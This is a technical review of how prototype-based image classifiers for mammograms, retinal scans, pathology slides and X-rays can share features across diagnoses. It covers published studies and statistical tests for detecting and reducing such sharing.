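In the original data, coloured patches occur only in the benign class. A check for shared features would therefore have passed all 43 prototypes, even though they are medically worthless. A low rate of sharing is a good result only if the prototypes also show medically relevant features.

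### A model whose disease prototypes were specific

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a prototype network can avoid the problem. Its model, Proto-BagNet, detects drusen, which are fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. It has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy eyes.

Proto-BagNet differs from ProtoPNet mainly in its backbone, where each latent patch depends on only 33 × 33 pixels of the image, so the displayed patch contains everything the match was based on. A ProtoPNet trained for comparison was slightly more accurate (99.8% versus 96.8%), but its prototypes covered almost the entire retina, so nobody could tell which part of the image mattered. Proto-BagNet also sets all weights between a prototype and the other class to zero.

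All five disease prototypes came from areas that contained drusen. An eye specialist shown the prototypes without context could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen". In 40 test images on which an ophthalmologist had marked the drusen, 84% of the regions that best matched a disease prototype contained drusen.

The model's precision and recall imply that it classified only one of 250 healthy scans as diseased, so disease prototypes must rarely have matched healthy eyes strongly. The researchers also masked the regions that matched the prototypes of an image's own class, one prototype at a time. This lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average in diseased eyes and raised it by 0.27 in healthy ones.

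But the researchers did not have the five healthy prototypes annotated, and these are more likely to be shared because an eye with a few drusen also has stretches of normal retina, which would match a prototype for healthy tissue. The researchers also didn't report how strongly each prototype responded to the other class.

The task is also unusually favourable. The diagnosis is the presence of drusen, so a picture of drusen is specific to it almost by definition. In breast imaging, benign and malignant cases can both contain a mass, so the model has to distinguish between types of mass. Proto-BagNet shows that prototypes can be class-specific when a disease has a small, distinctive sign, but the same result for benign and malignant masses would be much more impressive.

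### Evidence from related models

Classes should be more likely to share features in whole microscope slides, because each slide has one label but thousands of patches. *ProtoMIL* (Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to such slides. In one breast cancer collection, slides averaged 8,871 patches, and fewer than 10% of the patches contained tumour tissue. Much of a cancer slide therefore looks like a healthy slide.

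ProtoMIL weights each patch by its importance to the diagnosis and uses the same weights in the cluster and separation losses. In examples from colon tissue, important patches usually matched prototypes of the right class. But Rymarczyk and colleagues note that the patches nearest to a prototype sometimes come from more than one class. They regard such prototypes as misleading and prune them.

In *TPMIL* (2023), a model for brain tumour slides, the prototypes of two lower-grade tumours, astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma, were markedly closer to each other in latent space than to that of glioblastoma, a higher-grade tumour. This makes medical sense, but the experiments with birds showed that such distances don't reliably reflect what people see.

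*Interpretable Machine Learning for Oral Lesion Diagnosis through Prototypical Instances Identification* (2025) uses whole photographs of mouth lesions as prototypes and compares them with reference images for three diagnoses. Two prototypes for aphthous lesions, a kind of mouth ulcer, were closest by Euclidean distance to a reference image of a different diagnosis, although the paper is inconsistent about one of them. Every prototype, whatever its own diagnosis, was most similar to an aphthous reference image by a measure that compares image structure. The number of prototypes that resemble the wrong class therefore depends on the similarity measure.

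### How near each study comes to measuring shared features

| Study | What it measured | What it says about shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Carloni and colleagues, breast masses | One radiologist's ratings of how specific prototypes were to their class; number of prototypes pruned | Closest. Pruning removed 11 of 40 prototypes, probably for matching both classes, but some may have shown background |
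| Pathak and colleagues, mammograms | Whether prototypes lie on lesions, show one type of finding and favour the right class | Close. ProtoPNet's class-specific score was about what random weights would give, but the categories are coarse; look-alikes observed in one image |
| Nauta and colleagues, skin lesions and X-rays | Accuracy, number of non-zero weights, visual inspection | Fairly close. Errors imply matches across classes; almost no prototype counts for both classes by design |
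| Djoumessi and colleagues, retinal scans | Whether disease prototypes and their matches contain drusen | Fairly close, and encouraging for disease prototypes; healthy prototypes not examined |
| Rymarczyk and colleagues, tissue slides | Matches between patches and prototypes in example slides | Confirms that some prototypes have nearest patches from several classes |
| Choukali and colleagues, breast tissue | Three pathologists' ratings of medical relevance | Indirect. Doesn't separate shared features from shortcuts; varies greatly between training runs |
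| *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, mammograms and polyps | Overlap with physicians' boxes | Distant. Concerns location only |
| *TPMIL*, brain tumour slides | Latent distance between the prototypes of different tumours | Distant. Closeness may not be visible |
| *Interpretable Machine Learning for Oral Lesion Diagnosis through Prototypical Instances Identification*, mouth lesions | Similarity between whole-image prototypes and reference images | Distant. No image parts, and the answer depends on the similarity measure |

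## How to test a trained model for shared features

A team with a trained prototype network and a few hundred labelled images could count the features that classes share, which the published studies have not done. It would have to assemble its own method, because Elhadri and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate these networks' explanations. Some of the tests below are published, and others apply ordinary statistics to a new problem.

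| Test | Origin | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How well a prototype's score separates the classes | Ordinary statistics | Held-out images with class labels |
| Which classes its best matches come from | Published as a pruning rule; the calculation of chance is ordinary statistics | The same images |
| How close prototypes of different classes lie | Published for the model's own latent space; using a second space is an adaptation | The prototypes' patches and a second network |
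| Whether the displayed crop shows what the network responds to | Published | Images and full access to the network |
| Whether experts can tell the classes apart from the patches | Ordinary reader study | Patches from held-out images, several experts |
| How the scores change when someone covers or edits the pattern | Published, but for other purposes | Held-out images with marked lesions |

The test images must be new to the network, because projection makes each prototype identical to a training patch, and training images would exaggerate how well the prototype matches its own class. Each patient should contribute only one image, since two views of the same breast are not independent evidence. A doctor should recheck the labels of the images from other classes that match a prototype most strongly, because some of those labels will be wrong, as with an X-ray labelled "normal" that shows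 a hand with metal in it. The team has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, because prototypes vary between training runs.

In a hypothetical example, a malignant prototype shows a round mass with a bright outline. The team tests it on 100 benign and 100 malignant masses.

### How well one prototype's score separates the classes

The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier to compare whole models, but here it is calculated from the similarity score of a single prototype. The 200 images form 10,000 pairs of one malignant and one benign image. If the malignant image has the higher score in 5,500 of them, counting each tie as half a pair, the AUROC is 0.55.

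A malignant prototype with a value well below 0.5, the chance level, responds more strongly to benign images than to malignant ones, so it counts towards the wrong class. With more than two classes, the test compares the prototype's own class with all the others combined.

Chance alone can produce a value of 0.55. For a prototype that doesn't separate the classes, with m malignant and b benign images, the standard error of the AUROC is

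√((m + b + 1) / (12mb))

which is 0.041 for 100 images of each class. In 95% of samples, a useless prototype would therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58. If all 400 prototypes in a model were useless, about 20 would still fall outside this range. To measure an AUROC near 0.5 to within 0.05 either way, the team would need about 260 images of each class.

The AUROC also understates how informative a rare sign is when it appears. Sign A from the earlier example, which occurs in 80% of malignant and 70% of benign masses, has an AUROC of 0.55 if the score only records whether the sign is present. A sign that occurs in 10% of malignant and 1% of benign masses has almost the same AUROC, but its presence multiplies the odds of cancer by 10, while the presence of sign A multiplies them by only 1.14.

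The team should also count how many images of each class score above a cut-off, such as the lowest score at which the software would show the match to a radiologist. It should set the cut-off beforehand, using other images. Suppose 30 malignant and 25 benign masses exceed it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.9, so a match to the prototype isn't strong evidence of cancer, though it may be weak evidence.

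A prototype can have a good AUROC without being medically relevant. The skin model's prototypes for coloured calibration patches, for example, would have had a good AUROC. A good AUROC also doesn't show that a person could see the difference, or that the best match lay on the lesion.

Conversely, a prototype with an AUROC of 0.5 may still help the model. If dense tissue raises another malignant prototype's score in both classes, the last layer could use a dense-tissue prototype to correct for that. Deleting the dense-tissue prototype might then reduce accuracy, even though its patch would be a poor reason to call a mass malignant.

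### Which classes the best matches come from

Pathak and colleagues looked at each prototype's ten best-matching patches to see what findings they showed. Counting the classes these patches come from can also show how specific a prototype is.

Prototype networks already use a rough version of this count for pruning. In ProtoMIL, the model for microscope slides, Rymarczyk and colleagues take the k training patches nearest to a prototype and remove the prototype if fewer than r come from its own class. The software picks r to remove up to a chosen limit, a percentage of the prototypes, and the researchers set this limit so that training accuracy hardly falls. The number removed depends partly on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to lose, so it doesn't measure the rate of sharing.

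Schlinge and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's original pruning rule to models trained on photographs. On average, it removed about 108 of 2,000 bird prototypes (5%) and 175 of 1,960 car prototypes (9%). Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases, which is within the variation between runs. They still concluded that prototypes without a clear class contribute significantly to classification.

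The rule is much weaker when there are only two classes. Suppose at least three of six patches must come from the prototype's own class. A prototype that matches patches regardless of class would almost never pass with 200 equally common bird species, but it would pass 66% of the time with equal numbers of benign and malignant images.

**Six malignant matches out of ten.** Suppose six of the ten best matches to the example prototype are malignant. One can summarise the mix by its entropy, which is 0 bits if all the patches come from one class and 1 bit if two classes contribute equally:

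H = −(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

This looks like an almost perfectly mixed prototype. But if a prototype ignored the diagnosis, each match would be malignant with a probability of one half, and the chance of six or more would be

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 38%

The result is therefore compatible with a useful prototype, but also with one that doesn't distinguish the classes at all. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of malignant matches runs from 26% to 88%. In a balanced set, this corresponds to likelihood ratios between 0.36 and 7.2, so the pattern could be a moderate sign of a benign mass or a fairly strong sign of cancer. The previous test, which used 200 scores, was much more conclusive.

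At least nine of the ten would have to be malignant for the result to be less than 5% likely by chance. Even then, about four of 400 prototypes unrelated to the diagnosis would meet that threshold.

It's better to report the counts than the entropy, which doesn't reflect the size of the sample or how common each class is. If 60 of 100 matches were malignant, the entropy would still be 0.97 bits, but the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be only 3%. If only 12% of the images in the set were malignant, six malignant matches out of ten would be striking, with an estimated likelihood ratio of 11, but the entropy would again be 0.97 bits.

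Adding more patches to the list helps only up to a point, because the added patches are weaker matches. If the list included every image in a balanced set, half would be malignant regardless of what the prototype showed. A short list can hide sharing, since the ten best matches may all be malignant while the next fifty are mixed.

Schlinge and colleagues include entropy in QuanProto, their library of measures, and say it measures how well a prototype discriminates between classes. For each prototype, it divides the similarity scores from all the test images by the highest score, sorts them into ten bins and calculates the entropy of the bins. Lower entropy is supposed to be better.

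The formula doesn't use the class labels. This matters less for 200 bird species, because a good prototype should score low on nearly every image and high on a few. But with two equally common classes, a prototype that scores 1 on every malignant image and 0 on every benign one has an entropy of 1 bit. A prototype that gives every image the same score has an entropy of 0, the best possible value, although it can't distinguish the classes. A medical team shouldn't use this measure to look for shared features.

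### How close prototypes of different classes lie

QuanProto also measures the average cosine distance between the prototypes of different classes, and between the image patches nearest to those prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues found that these distances were low for ProtoPNet, with or without pruning.

The average distance between benign and malignant prototypes is a poor way to find look-alikes. Suppose a model has 200 prototypes for each class, and each malignant prototype is identical to a different benign one. Then 200 of the 40,000 benign-malignant pairs are at a distance of 0. If all the other pairs are at a distance of 1, the average is 0.995, which looks like excellent separation between the classes.

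QuanProto's way of grouping prototypes adds another problem. It assigns the five prototypes that respond most strongly to each image to that image's class, so that models with and without class-assigned prototypes are treated alike. A prototype can therefore belong to both classes. But the formula compares each class's prototypes only with prototypes outside that group, so the average leaves out the distance of 0 between a shared prototype and itself, which would reveal the sharing.

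The team should list the nearest benign prototype to each malignant one, and the nearest malignant prototype to each benign one. One possible threshold for closeness is the typical distance between patches of the same lesion in the two views of a breast. Any benign and malignant pair closer together than that is worth inspecting.

Searching for close pairs in the model's latent space would still miss look-alikes that lie far apart there. Rymarczyk and colleagues found such pairs when developing ProtoPShare and suspected that differences in colour distribution were one cause. A second space can help if it comes from a network that never learned the diagnoses. The team testing the model crops the patches, converts each one into a feature vector with that network, and looks for close pairs again.

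One candidate is DINO, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), by Zhijie Zhu and colleagues, uses DINO features to build prototypes for birds, cars and dogs because these features already represent object parts well. The paper doesn't use them to check another model's prototypes.

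Distances from a network trained on everyday photographs may not match a radiologist's judgment of similarity. The network might rate all mammogram patches as similar, or group them by brightness. Elhadri and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity is unreliable. So the distances are best used to choose which pairs to show to an expert, who can decide whether they look alike.

**The Distinctiveness Score.** Zhu and colleagues' paper introduces a measure of how little the matches of a class's prototypes overlap in an image. It compares only prototypes of the same class, so it does not directly test for features shared between classes. For each test image, the calculation places a box of fixed size around the best match of every prototype of the image's true class. The overlap of two boxes is their shared area divided by their combined area. The score is 1 minus the average overlap over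 all pairs and images. If two of three boxes coincide and the third overlaps neither, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.67.

A low score reveals duplicate prototypes within a class but not similar prototypes across classes, because the calculation leaves out the other class's prototypes. A benign and a malignant prototype could match the same mass in every image without lowering the score.

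One could instead calculate the overlap for benign–malignant pairs of prototypes. A high overlap would suggest that the two prototypes respond to the same structure, but one might respond to its margin and the other to its texture. Similar prototypes can also have a low overlap, since they may match two similar masses in different places.

### Whether the crop shows what the network responds to

Before anyone compares patches by eye, the team needs to check that the patches show the regions that produced the similarity scores. The standard method locates a patch by enlarging the similarity map, but each cell in that map may depend on a much larger area of the image, or even all of it.

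In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared the standard visualisation method with prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to individual pixels. Their deletion test blackens the pixels a method marks as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measures how much of the similarity score remains at the same location. A lower remaining score means the method was better at finding the pixels that determine the score.

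They ran the test on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, a prototype network that classifies images with a decision tree and shares its prototypes among all classes. These are the average shares of the score left for patches in test images, all with the same type of backbone:

| Model and images | Standard method | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 68% | 94% |
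| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 71% | 97% |

For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet on cars, the standard method was only slightly better than choosing pixels at random.

Bad crops can make a model look worse than it is. With the standard method, 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes seemed to show background (less than 5% of the crop overlapped with the bird), compared with only 0.5% with PRP. The gap was much smaller for ProtoPNet with the same backbone, at 2.1% with the standard method and 1.4% with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute this smaller gap to the images being cropped to the bird.

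The same error could make prototypes for different features look alike. Suppose a benign prototype responds to a smooth margin and a malignant one to a spiculated margin, but both boxes show the grey interior of the mass instead of the margin. An expert would say that the patches show the same feature, although the network responds to two different ones.

Bad crops can also hide a feature that two prototypes share. If a benign and a malignant prototype both respond to a white band at the edge of the scan, but their boxes show two different masses, someone relying on the boxes won't notice the band. An earlier version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), cites a finding that ProtoPNet's imprecise crops can hide a model's reliance on artefacts such as watermarks.

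The team should therefore make crops with both methods and run the deletion test on each. If blackening the displayed area barely changes the score, the crop is not fit for an expert to judge. The right crop size also depends on the network. For ProtoPNet prototypes in the bird and car models, deleting less than 2% of the image lowered the score by more than 80% with one backbone, but the same drop required deleting around 7% with another.

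QuanProto's complementary check adds faint noise everywhere outside the box and measures how much the score changes. A large change means the score depends on something outside the box. Schlinge and colleagues used PRP for their own crops, following the results of Xu-Darme and colleagues.

PRP is better but not exact, since the test patches kept more than 60% of their score even after the pixels it selected were deleted. Replacing deleted pixels with black is also a poor choice for mammograms, because some prototypes respond to black background. Filling the area with nearby tissue would be safer.

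### Whether experts can tell the classes apart

Once the crops are trustworthy, radiologists can judge them blind. For each prototype, the team picks ten matching patches from malignant held-out images and ten from benign ones, all above the same similarity cut-off. The team shuffles the patches and hides the patients' diagnoses, the prototype's class and the model's prediction. A radiologist then says whether each patch looks benign or malignant.

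Someone who guesses will get about ten of the 20 right. A score of 15 or more would happen by chance only 2% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the patches look different between the classes. A radiologist who scores near ten may be looking at a shared feature. If the team can't find ten benign patches above the cut-off in a large set, that already suggests the prototype is specific to cancer.

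To count look-alikes, the team can also show the radiologist pairs of unlabelled patches, one from a benign prototype and one from a malignant prototype, and ask whether both show the same finding. For comparison, some pairs should be ones that the distance tests didn't pick out.

This differs from the rating task in Carloni and colleagues' study, where the radiologist judged how specific a prototype was to its stated class. No hidden-label test of a medical prototype network seems to have been published. Elhadri and colleagues say that expert evaluation on the real task is often considered the best kind but is rare because of its cost. Judging 20 patches for each of 400 prototypes would take 8,000 decisions per radiologist. Limiting the test to the 20 prototypes that the software displays most often would reduce this to 400 decisions. At least three radiologists should take part, because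 experts disagree.

A radiologist may also misclassify a patch because it shows too little of the lesion, especially if the lesion is a benign mass. She should therefore classify the whole lesions too, in a separate session. If she classifies 80% of the lesions correctly but only 50% of the patches, the patches lack information she normally uses.

The results are more useful alongside the AUROC. If a prototype's score separates the classes well but radiologists can't tell its patches apart, the network is probably using a difference that people don't see. The prediction may be sound, but the patch doesn't explain it. If radiologists can easily tell the patches apart but the score doesn't separate the classes, the network isn't using a visible difference that could help it.

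### Covering or editing the pattern

The tests so far show associations. To find out whether a particular pattern causes the scores, someone has to change that pattern in the image and run the changed image through the network.

Consider the earlier benign mass with a round, bright outline. The benign prototype scored 1.79 and the malignant one 1.61, and the model gave benign a probability of 57%. Suppose the team covers the mass with ordinary tissue, and the scores fall to 0.30 and 0.25. With the initial weights, the new class totals are

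benign: 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175

malignant: 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.10

The probability of benign is now about 52%. Both prototypes' scores fell by more than 80%, but the probability changed by only five percentage points. So the mass provides most of the evidence for both classes but does little to decide between them, as expected of a shared feature.

To find out which properties of the mass the classes share, the team has to change one property at a time, for example by blurring the outline while leaving the interior alone. Covering the whole mass doesn't show which ones are shared. If both scores fall by similar amounts when the outline is blurred, the prototypes share the outline. Elhadri and colleagues recommend controlled changes like this because they test the classifier directly, whereas a second AI model's written description of the patch might not match what the classifier does.

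The masking test by Djoumessi and colleagues covered only matches to prototypes of the image's own class. To detect shared features, one has to record the scores of both classes' prototypes after every change.

The calculation needs two controls. The first is to cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the breast, since any artificial edit may disturb the network. The second is to measure the prototype's score at the original location, which shows whether the edit worked. The prototype's overall score is not enough because ProtoPNet uses the best match in the whole image. If the team covers that match, the second-best one may replace it, and the overall score will hardly fall.

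The main limitation is that realistic edits are difficult to make. A blurred outline may look unlike any real mass, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network handles images from real patients. An edit can also change several properties at once. The team should repeat the test on many images, because a result for one mass may not apply to others.

### Checking the tests on planted patterns

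Nobody knows for certain which features the network should have found in real scans. A team can avoid this problem by making synthetic images in which it knows what those features are.

In *ProteinPNet*, McConnell, Sun and colleagues (2025) used artificial images to test a prototype network designed for images of proteins in tumour tissue. The artificial images belonged to two classes and contained small patterns of three connected points. Some patterns occurred in both classes, and each class also had one pattern unique to it. A good network should base its prototypes on the unique patterns and ignore the shared ones.

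The network classified every image correctly in all five runs. In each run, a prototype for at least one class responded to exactly the area of the planted pattern. But in one run, a prototype showed white space instead, because the network had learned to recognise one class by the absence of the other's pattern.

That is a sensible way to classify the images, because an image without the first class's pattern must belong to the second. But white space occurs in both classes, so the displayed patch is misleading even though accuracy is 100%. In another example, a neutral pattern partly covered the unique one, and a viewer could easily mistake the neutral pattern for the reason for the classification.

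McConnell and colleagues used this data to test their network, but a medical team could adapt it to test methods for finding shared features. The team would add one faint mark to half of all mammograms, regardless of diagnosis, and a different mark only to malignant ones, then train a copy of its network on these images. The tests above should flag any prototype that shows the first mark and pass any that shows the second. If they don't, the team has little reason to trust the tests on real findings.

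Success with planted marks would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the marks have clear edges and known positions, while the difference between a benign and a malignant margin may be gradual. The *ProteinPNet* experiments also used only one prototype per class, according to their training details, so they don't show what happens in a model with hundreds of prototypes.

In the same paper, McConnell and colleagues trained the network to distinguish two types of lung cancer, then kept the backbone and replaced the learned prototypes with random patches. Accuracy fell by only 6.2 percentage points from 80.7%, while always choosing the more common type would give 60.5%. Random patches can evidently carry a fair amount of information when the backbone is good. As another control, a team could calculate the AUROC of 400 random patches in its own model and check whether the learned prototypes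 do better.

### A warning for a single case

A radiologist can't run these tests on each patient, but the software can warn her when an image matches prototypes of both classes well. *MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) describes a medical image transformer with separate prototypes for each class. It reports that correctly classified mammograms usually matched typical benign or malignant prototypes strongly, while more ambiguous ones had "weaker or competing prototype similarities".

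This observation is based on visual inspection, and the paper shows only three mammograms. It gives no threshold for what counts as competition and no error rate for the affected cases.

A team could test whether a small difference between the top benign and malignant scores warns of a wrong prediction. For each held-out image, it would calculate the absolute difference between the highest benign prototype score and the highest malignant one. In the 57% example, the difference is 0.18. The team would then set aside the 10%, 30% and 50% of images with the smallest differences and measure accuracy on the remaining images. The warning is useful only if that accuracy rises.

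Sibhai and colleagues report this kind of result for a different signal, their model's uncertainty estimate. On CBIS-DDSM mammograms, accuracy was 69% with the most uncertain 10% of cases excluded and 80% with the most uncertain half excluded. These figures come from the setting that scored best of 15 on their overall measure, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

A warning based on competing prototypes has two weaknesses. If a model has many look-alike prototypes in different classes, nearly every case will trigger the warning, and radiologists will learn to ignore it. The warning also fails when a shared feature has a prototype in only one class. A benign mass with a bright outline could closely match a malignant prototype and no benign one, and the software would present a wrong diagnosis as a clear case.

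## Ways to reduce or disclose shared features

A team that finds shared features in its network can retrain it with labels for imaging findings, change how the prototypes are spaced in latent space, or delete individual prototypes. It can also leave the model unchanged and tell users how specific each patch is to its class. Most studies of these methods measured accuracy, location or latent distance, so their effect on sharing between diagnoses is largely inferred.

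### Naming the finding before weighing it

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. Its validation accuracy was high, but it relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. They replaced it with *IAIA-BL*, a network that compares a crop of the breast mass with prototypes for types of margin, such as spiculated, indistinct (fuzzy) and circumscribed (clearly defined), and scores each type. It then predicts malignancy from the margin scores alone.

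Suppose 40% of malignant and 20% of benign masses have an indistinct margin. An ordinary ProtoPNet might learn a prototype of such a margin for each diagnosis and label one "malignant" and the other "benign", although they look the same. The two-step network labels the patch "indistinct margin", which is correct for both groups of patients. A separate number in the second step sets how strongly that margin counts towards cancer.

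A radiologist can then check the two claims separately. She may disagree that the margin is indistinct, or agree but think the model gives it too much weight, since in this example it only doubles the odds of cancer. She also has to inspect only a few weights, one for each type of margin, instead of hundreds for individual prototypes. The classes still share features, but those features are no longer labeled with a diagnosis.

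The strength of the evidence matters because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. If a circumscribed margin lowered the probability of cancer from 10% to 4%, it would be evidence that the mass is benign, but doctors would still recommend a biopsy.

Barnett and colleagues also added a penalty based on a radiologist's drawings, which mark the relevant part of the margin in 30 of the dataset's 1,136 images (from 484 patients). On these 30 images, training penalises a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or anywhere in an image of a different margin type. ProtoPNet's separation loss, by comparison, acts only on the closest match.

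The penalty makes sense here because the classes are visual categories, and a prototype for spiculated margins shouldn't respond to circumscribed margins. If the classes were diagnoses, the same penalty would penalize a prototype for correctly responding to an oval outline in both benign and malignant masses.

Barnett and colleagues report that their network classified margins no less accurately than a conventional network trained on the same data. It was also more likely to highlight the lesion and less likely to highlight healthy tissue. The highlighting result concerns only location, so it doesn't show whether the prototypes for two margin types look alike, or how often each one matches benign and malignant masses.

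*Proto-Caps* uses prototypes for several attributes of lung nodules at once. It was trained on CT scans in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule's likelihood of malignancy and eight attributes, including roundness, margin, spiculation and texture. The network has a separate vector of 16 numbers for each attribute and several prototypes for each attribute value.

For a new nodule, the network finds the prototype nearest to each attribute vector. That prototype supplies both the attribute score and the example picture, and the network predicts malignancy from the chosen prototypes. The user might see one earlier nodule as an example of high roundness and another as an example of a sharp margin. The display names each attribute, which helps users who would otherwise have to guess which property of a patch matters.

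The researchers report that their method outperforms existing explainable methods on two public datasets. They also tested whether the predictions and explanations contain the same information, and how varied the prototypes are. Neither test measures how often each prototype appears in benign and malignant nodules, but the design would make this easy to count.

Using named attributes requires experts to label every attribute for at least part of the training data, and they often disagree. A sign that isn't on the list can't have its own prototype, but it might still influence a named score, so that the score for "margin" also reflects some unnamed texture. *GRAPE* cites earlier work showing that models built on named findings can be misaligned with what the names mean.

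Names also don't make a wrong prediction harmless, as the test of this model with six radiologists suggests.

### Changing the distances between prototypes

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, combine named findings with a loss that separates them. Their network first learns to locate findings such as fluid in the lung or an enlarged heart, and summarises each one as a vector. It then trains prototypes for each finding. In the version with one prototype per finding, the loss is

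ℓ = −log( exp(λ · s_own) / Σₖ exp(λ · sₖ) )

where sₖ is the cosine similarity between the vector and the prototype for finding k, s_own is the similarity to the correct one, and λ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose there are two findings and λ is 10. If the similarities are 0.8 for the correct finding and 0.7 for the other, the loss is 0.31. If the second similarity falls to 0.4, the loss is only 0.02. As with cross-entropy in ProtoPNet, there is little pressure to separate the prototypes further once the gap is large enough.

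This study comes closest to measuring sharing before and after a change. The researchers compared vectors from different images. Vectors for the same finding became more similar, and vectors for different findings became less similar. But they measured this between findings, not diagnoses, and in the model's own latent space.

They also report good classification results, measured by macro-F1, which averages each class's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). Their model scored 94.4% on a collection of tuberculosis X-rays, compared with 94.1% for the best ProtoPNet. The differences were larger on a second X-ray collection (54.6% versus 41.4%) and on skin lesions (71.5% versus 38.5%).

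The tuberculosis result may depend heavily on the set-up. *GRAPE* rebuilt the model and trained it on the same collection, and the rebuilt model's macro-F1 ranged from about 71% to 80% across experiments. *GRAPE* used three findings instead of 14 and a different training procedure, so this isn't an exact replication.

**Perpendicular prototypes.** *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training and makes them all perpendicular to one another. With two classes and five prototypes per class, the network has ten output channels, and each prototype is the direction of one channel. Training changes only the network that turns images into these channels.

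A softmax divides a total of 1 among the ten channels at every location in the image, so a benign and a malignant prototype can't both score highly at the same place. The network takes the maximum of each channel over the image and compares these ten values with an ideal list for each class, in which the class's own five channels are equally active and the others are zero.

This method reached 85.6% accuracy on photographs of birds, compared with 84.2% for the same backbone without prototypes and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. Carretero and colleagues did not test it on medical images.

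One score measures how often prototypes of the same class peak at the same spot. It runs from 0%, when every prototype has its own location, to 100%, when all of them share one. Adding the softmax lowered the score from 77% to 2% on the bird dataset, with similar drops on four other datasets. The softmax therefore greatly reduced duplicates within a class, but the score does not compare prototypes from different classes.

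The usual measure of separation between classes would be meaningless for this network because any benign prototype has a cosine distance of exactly 1 from any malignant one, even before training. After training, a benign channel could still respond to a bright outline in one mass and a malignant channel to a similar outline in another, if the network can distinguish the two by texture. Carretero and colleagues themselves say that having no shared prototypes can be restrictive when attributes recur across categories.

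Lin, Kuo and Chen (2026), in *Purification and Regulation*, argue that a network should separate chest diseases according to how often they occur together, instead of pushing them all equally far apart. Each of their prototypes is an average that represents a whole class, with no image patch to show a doctor. The study is therefore relevant to how a network should space its classes, but not to whether its explanations look alike.

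For each pair of diseases, one method divides the number of images showing both by the number showing at least one. If 1,000 images show edema, 800 show an enlarged heart and 300 show both, the result is 300 / 1,500 = 0.20. Training then pulls the two diseases' prototypes together if their cosine similarity is below 0.20 and pushes them apart if it is above 0.25. A stricter rule keeps healthy images away from every disease.

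The researchers compared this with pushing all classes apart and with pulling them all together:

| X-ray collection | Macro-F1, all pushed apart | Macro-F1, all pulled together | Macro-F1, adapted to co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 47.1% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 40.5% | 42.5% | 46.3% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Maximal separation was the worst choice on all three collections, which fits the suspicion that ProtoPNet's separation loss is harmful when diseases occur together, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. On CheXpert, the adapted model found 87% of the disease labels instead of 76%, while precision stayed at about 36%. But average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images regardless of cut-off, was slightly lower than with either alternative.

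The model may have answered "yes" more often. Each test round involved three diseases, so each disease was plausibly present in a third of the test images. In that case, a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 50%. Lin and colleagues show that their method improves recall, but not that it represents the diseases better.

### Whether greater distance makes patches look different

None of these results shows that prototypes further apart in latent space have patches a person can tell apart. The earlier albatross example gives some reason to doubt this, because training pushed the two species' prototypes apart and some still showed the same sea.

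Increasing the separation between classes can help when the images don't also differ in ways that people overlook. If two masses differ only in the shape of their margins, a network that has to separate them must use the shape. But mammograms also differ in noise, contrast and fine texture, and the network could use any of these instead. A team could vary compression and contrast at random during training, so that the network can't rely on them, and then increase the separation. This combination is a suggestion based on the compression experiments described earlier, and it wouldn't remove every difference that people overlook.

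The direct test would be to train the network with and without the extra separation, then repeat the blind test with radiologists on both versions.

### Deleting prototypes by hand

The last layer of a prototype network is a simple sum, so a person can remove a prototype from the decision just by setting its weights to zero. Nauta and colleagues did this with the skin model that used coloured calibration patches as evidence for a benign lesion. They disabled every prototype that overlapped with a calibration patch in at least 20% of the places where the model found it.

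| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign lesions with calibration patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign lesions without them | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant lesions | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant lesions with calibration patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The correction almost completely repaired the model's behaviour on the altered images and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For benign lesions with calibration patches, the average number of prototypes in an explanation fell from 13.6 to 2.6. The model still classified nearly all of these lesions correctly because it had learned enough other evidence to do so without the shortcut.

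In the hip model, 20 of the 42 fracture prototypes responded only to a view that the hospital takes in the emergency room when patients can't move. These patients often have a broken hip, so the model can predict a fracture from the type of view without detecting the break. After Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the model had fewer features left to use, and it gave both classes a score of zero for roughly half the images with that view. A zero score is less misleading than a diagnosis based on the view, but it leaves the doctor without a prediction.

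Both experiments removed shortcuts. The calibration patches appeared in only one class of the training data, so the results don't show the effect of removing a feature that both classes share.

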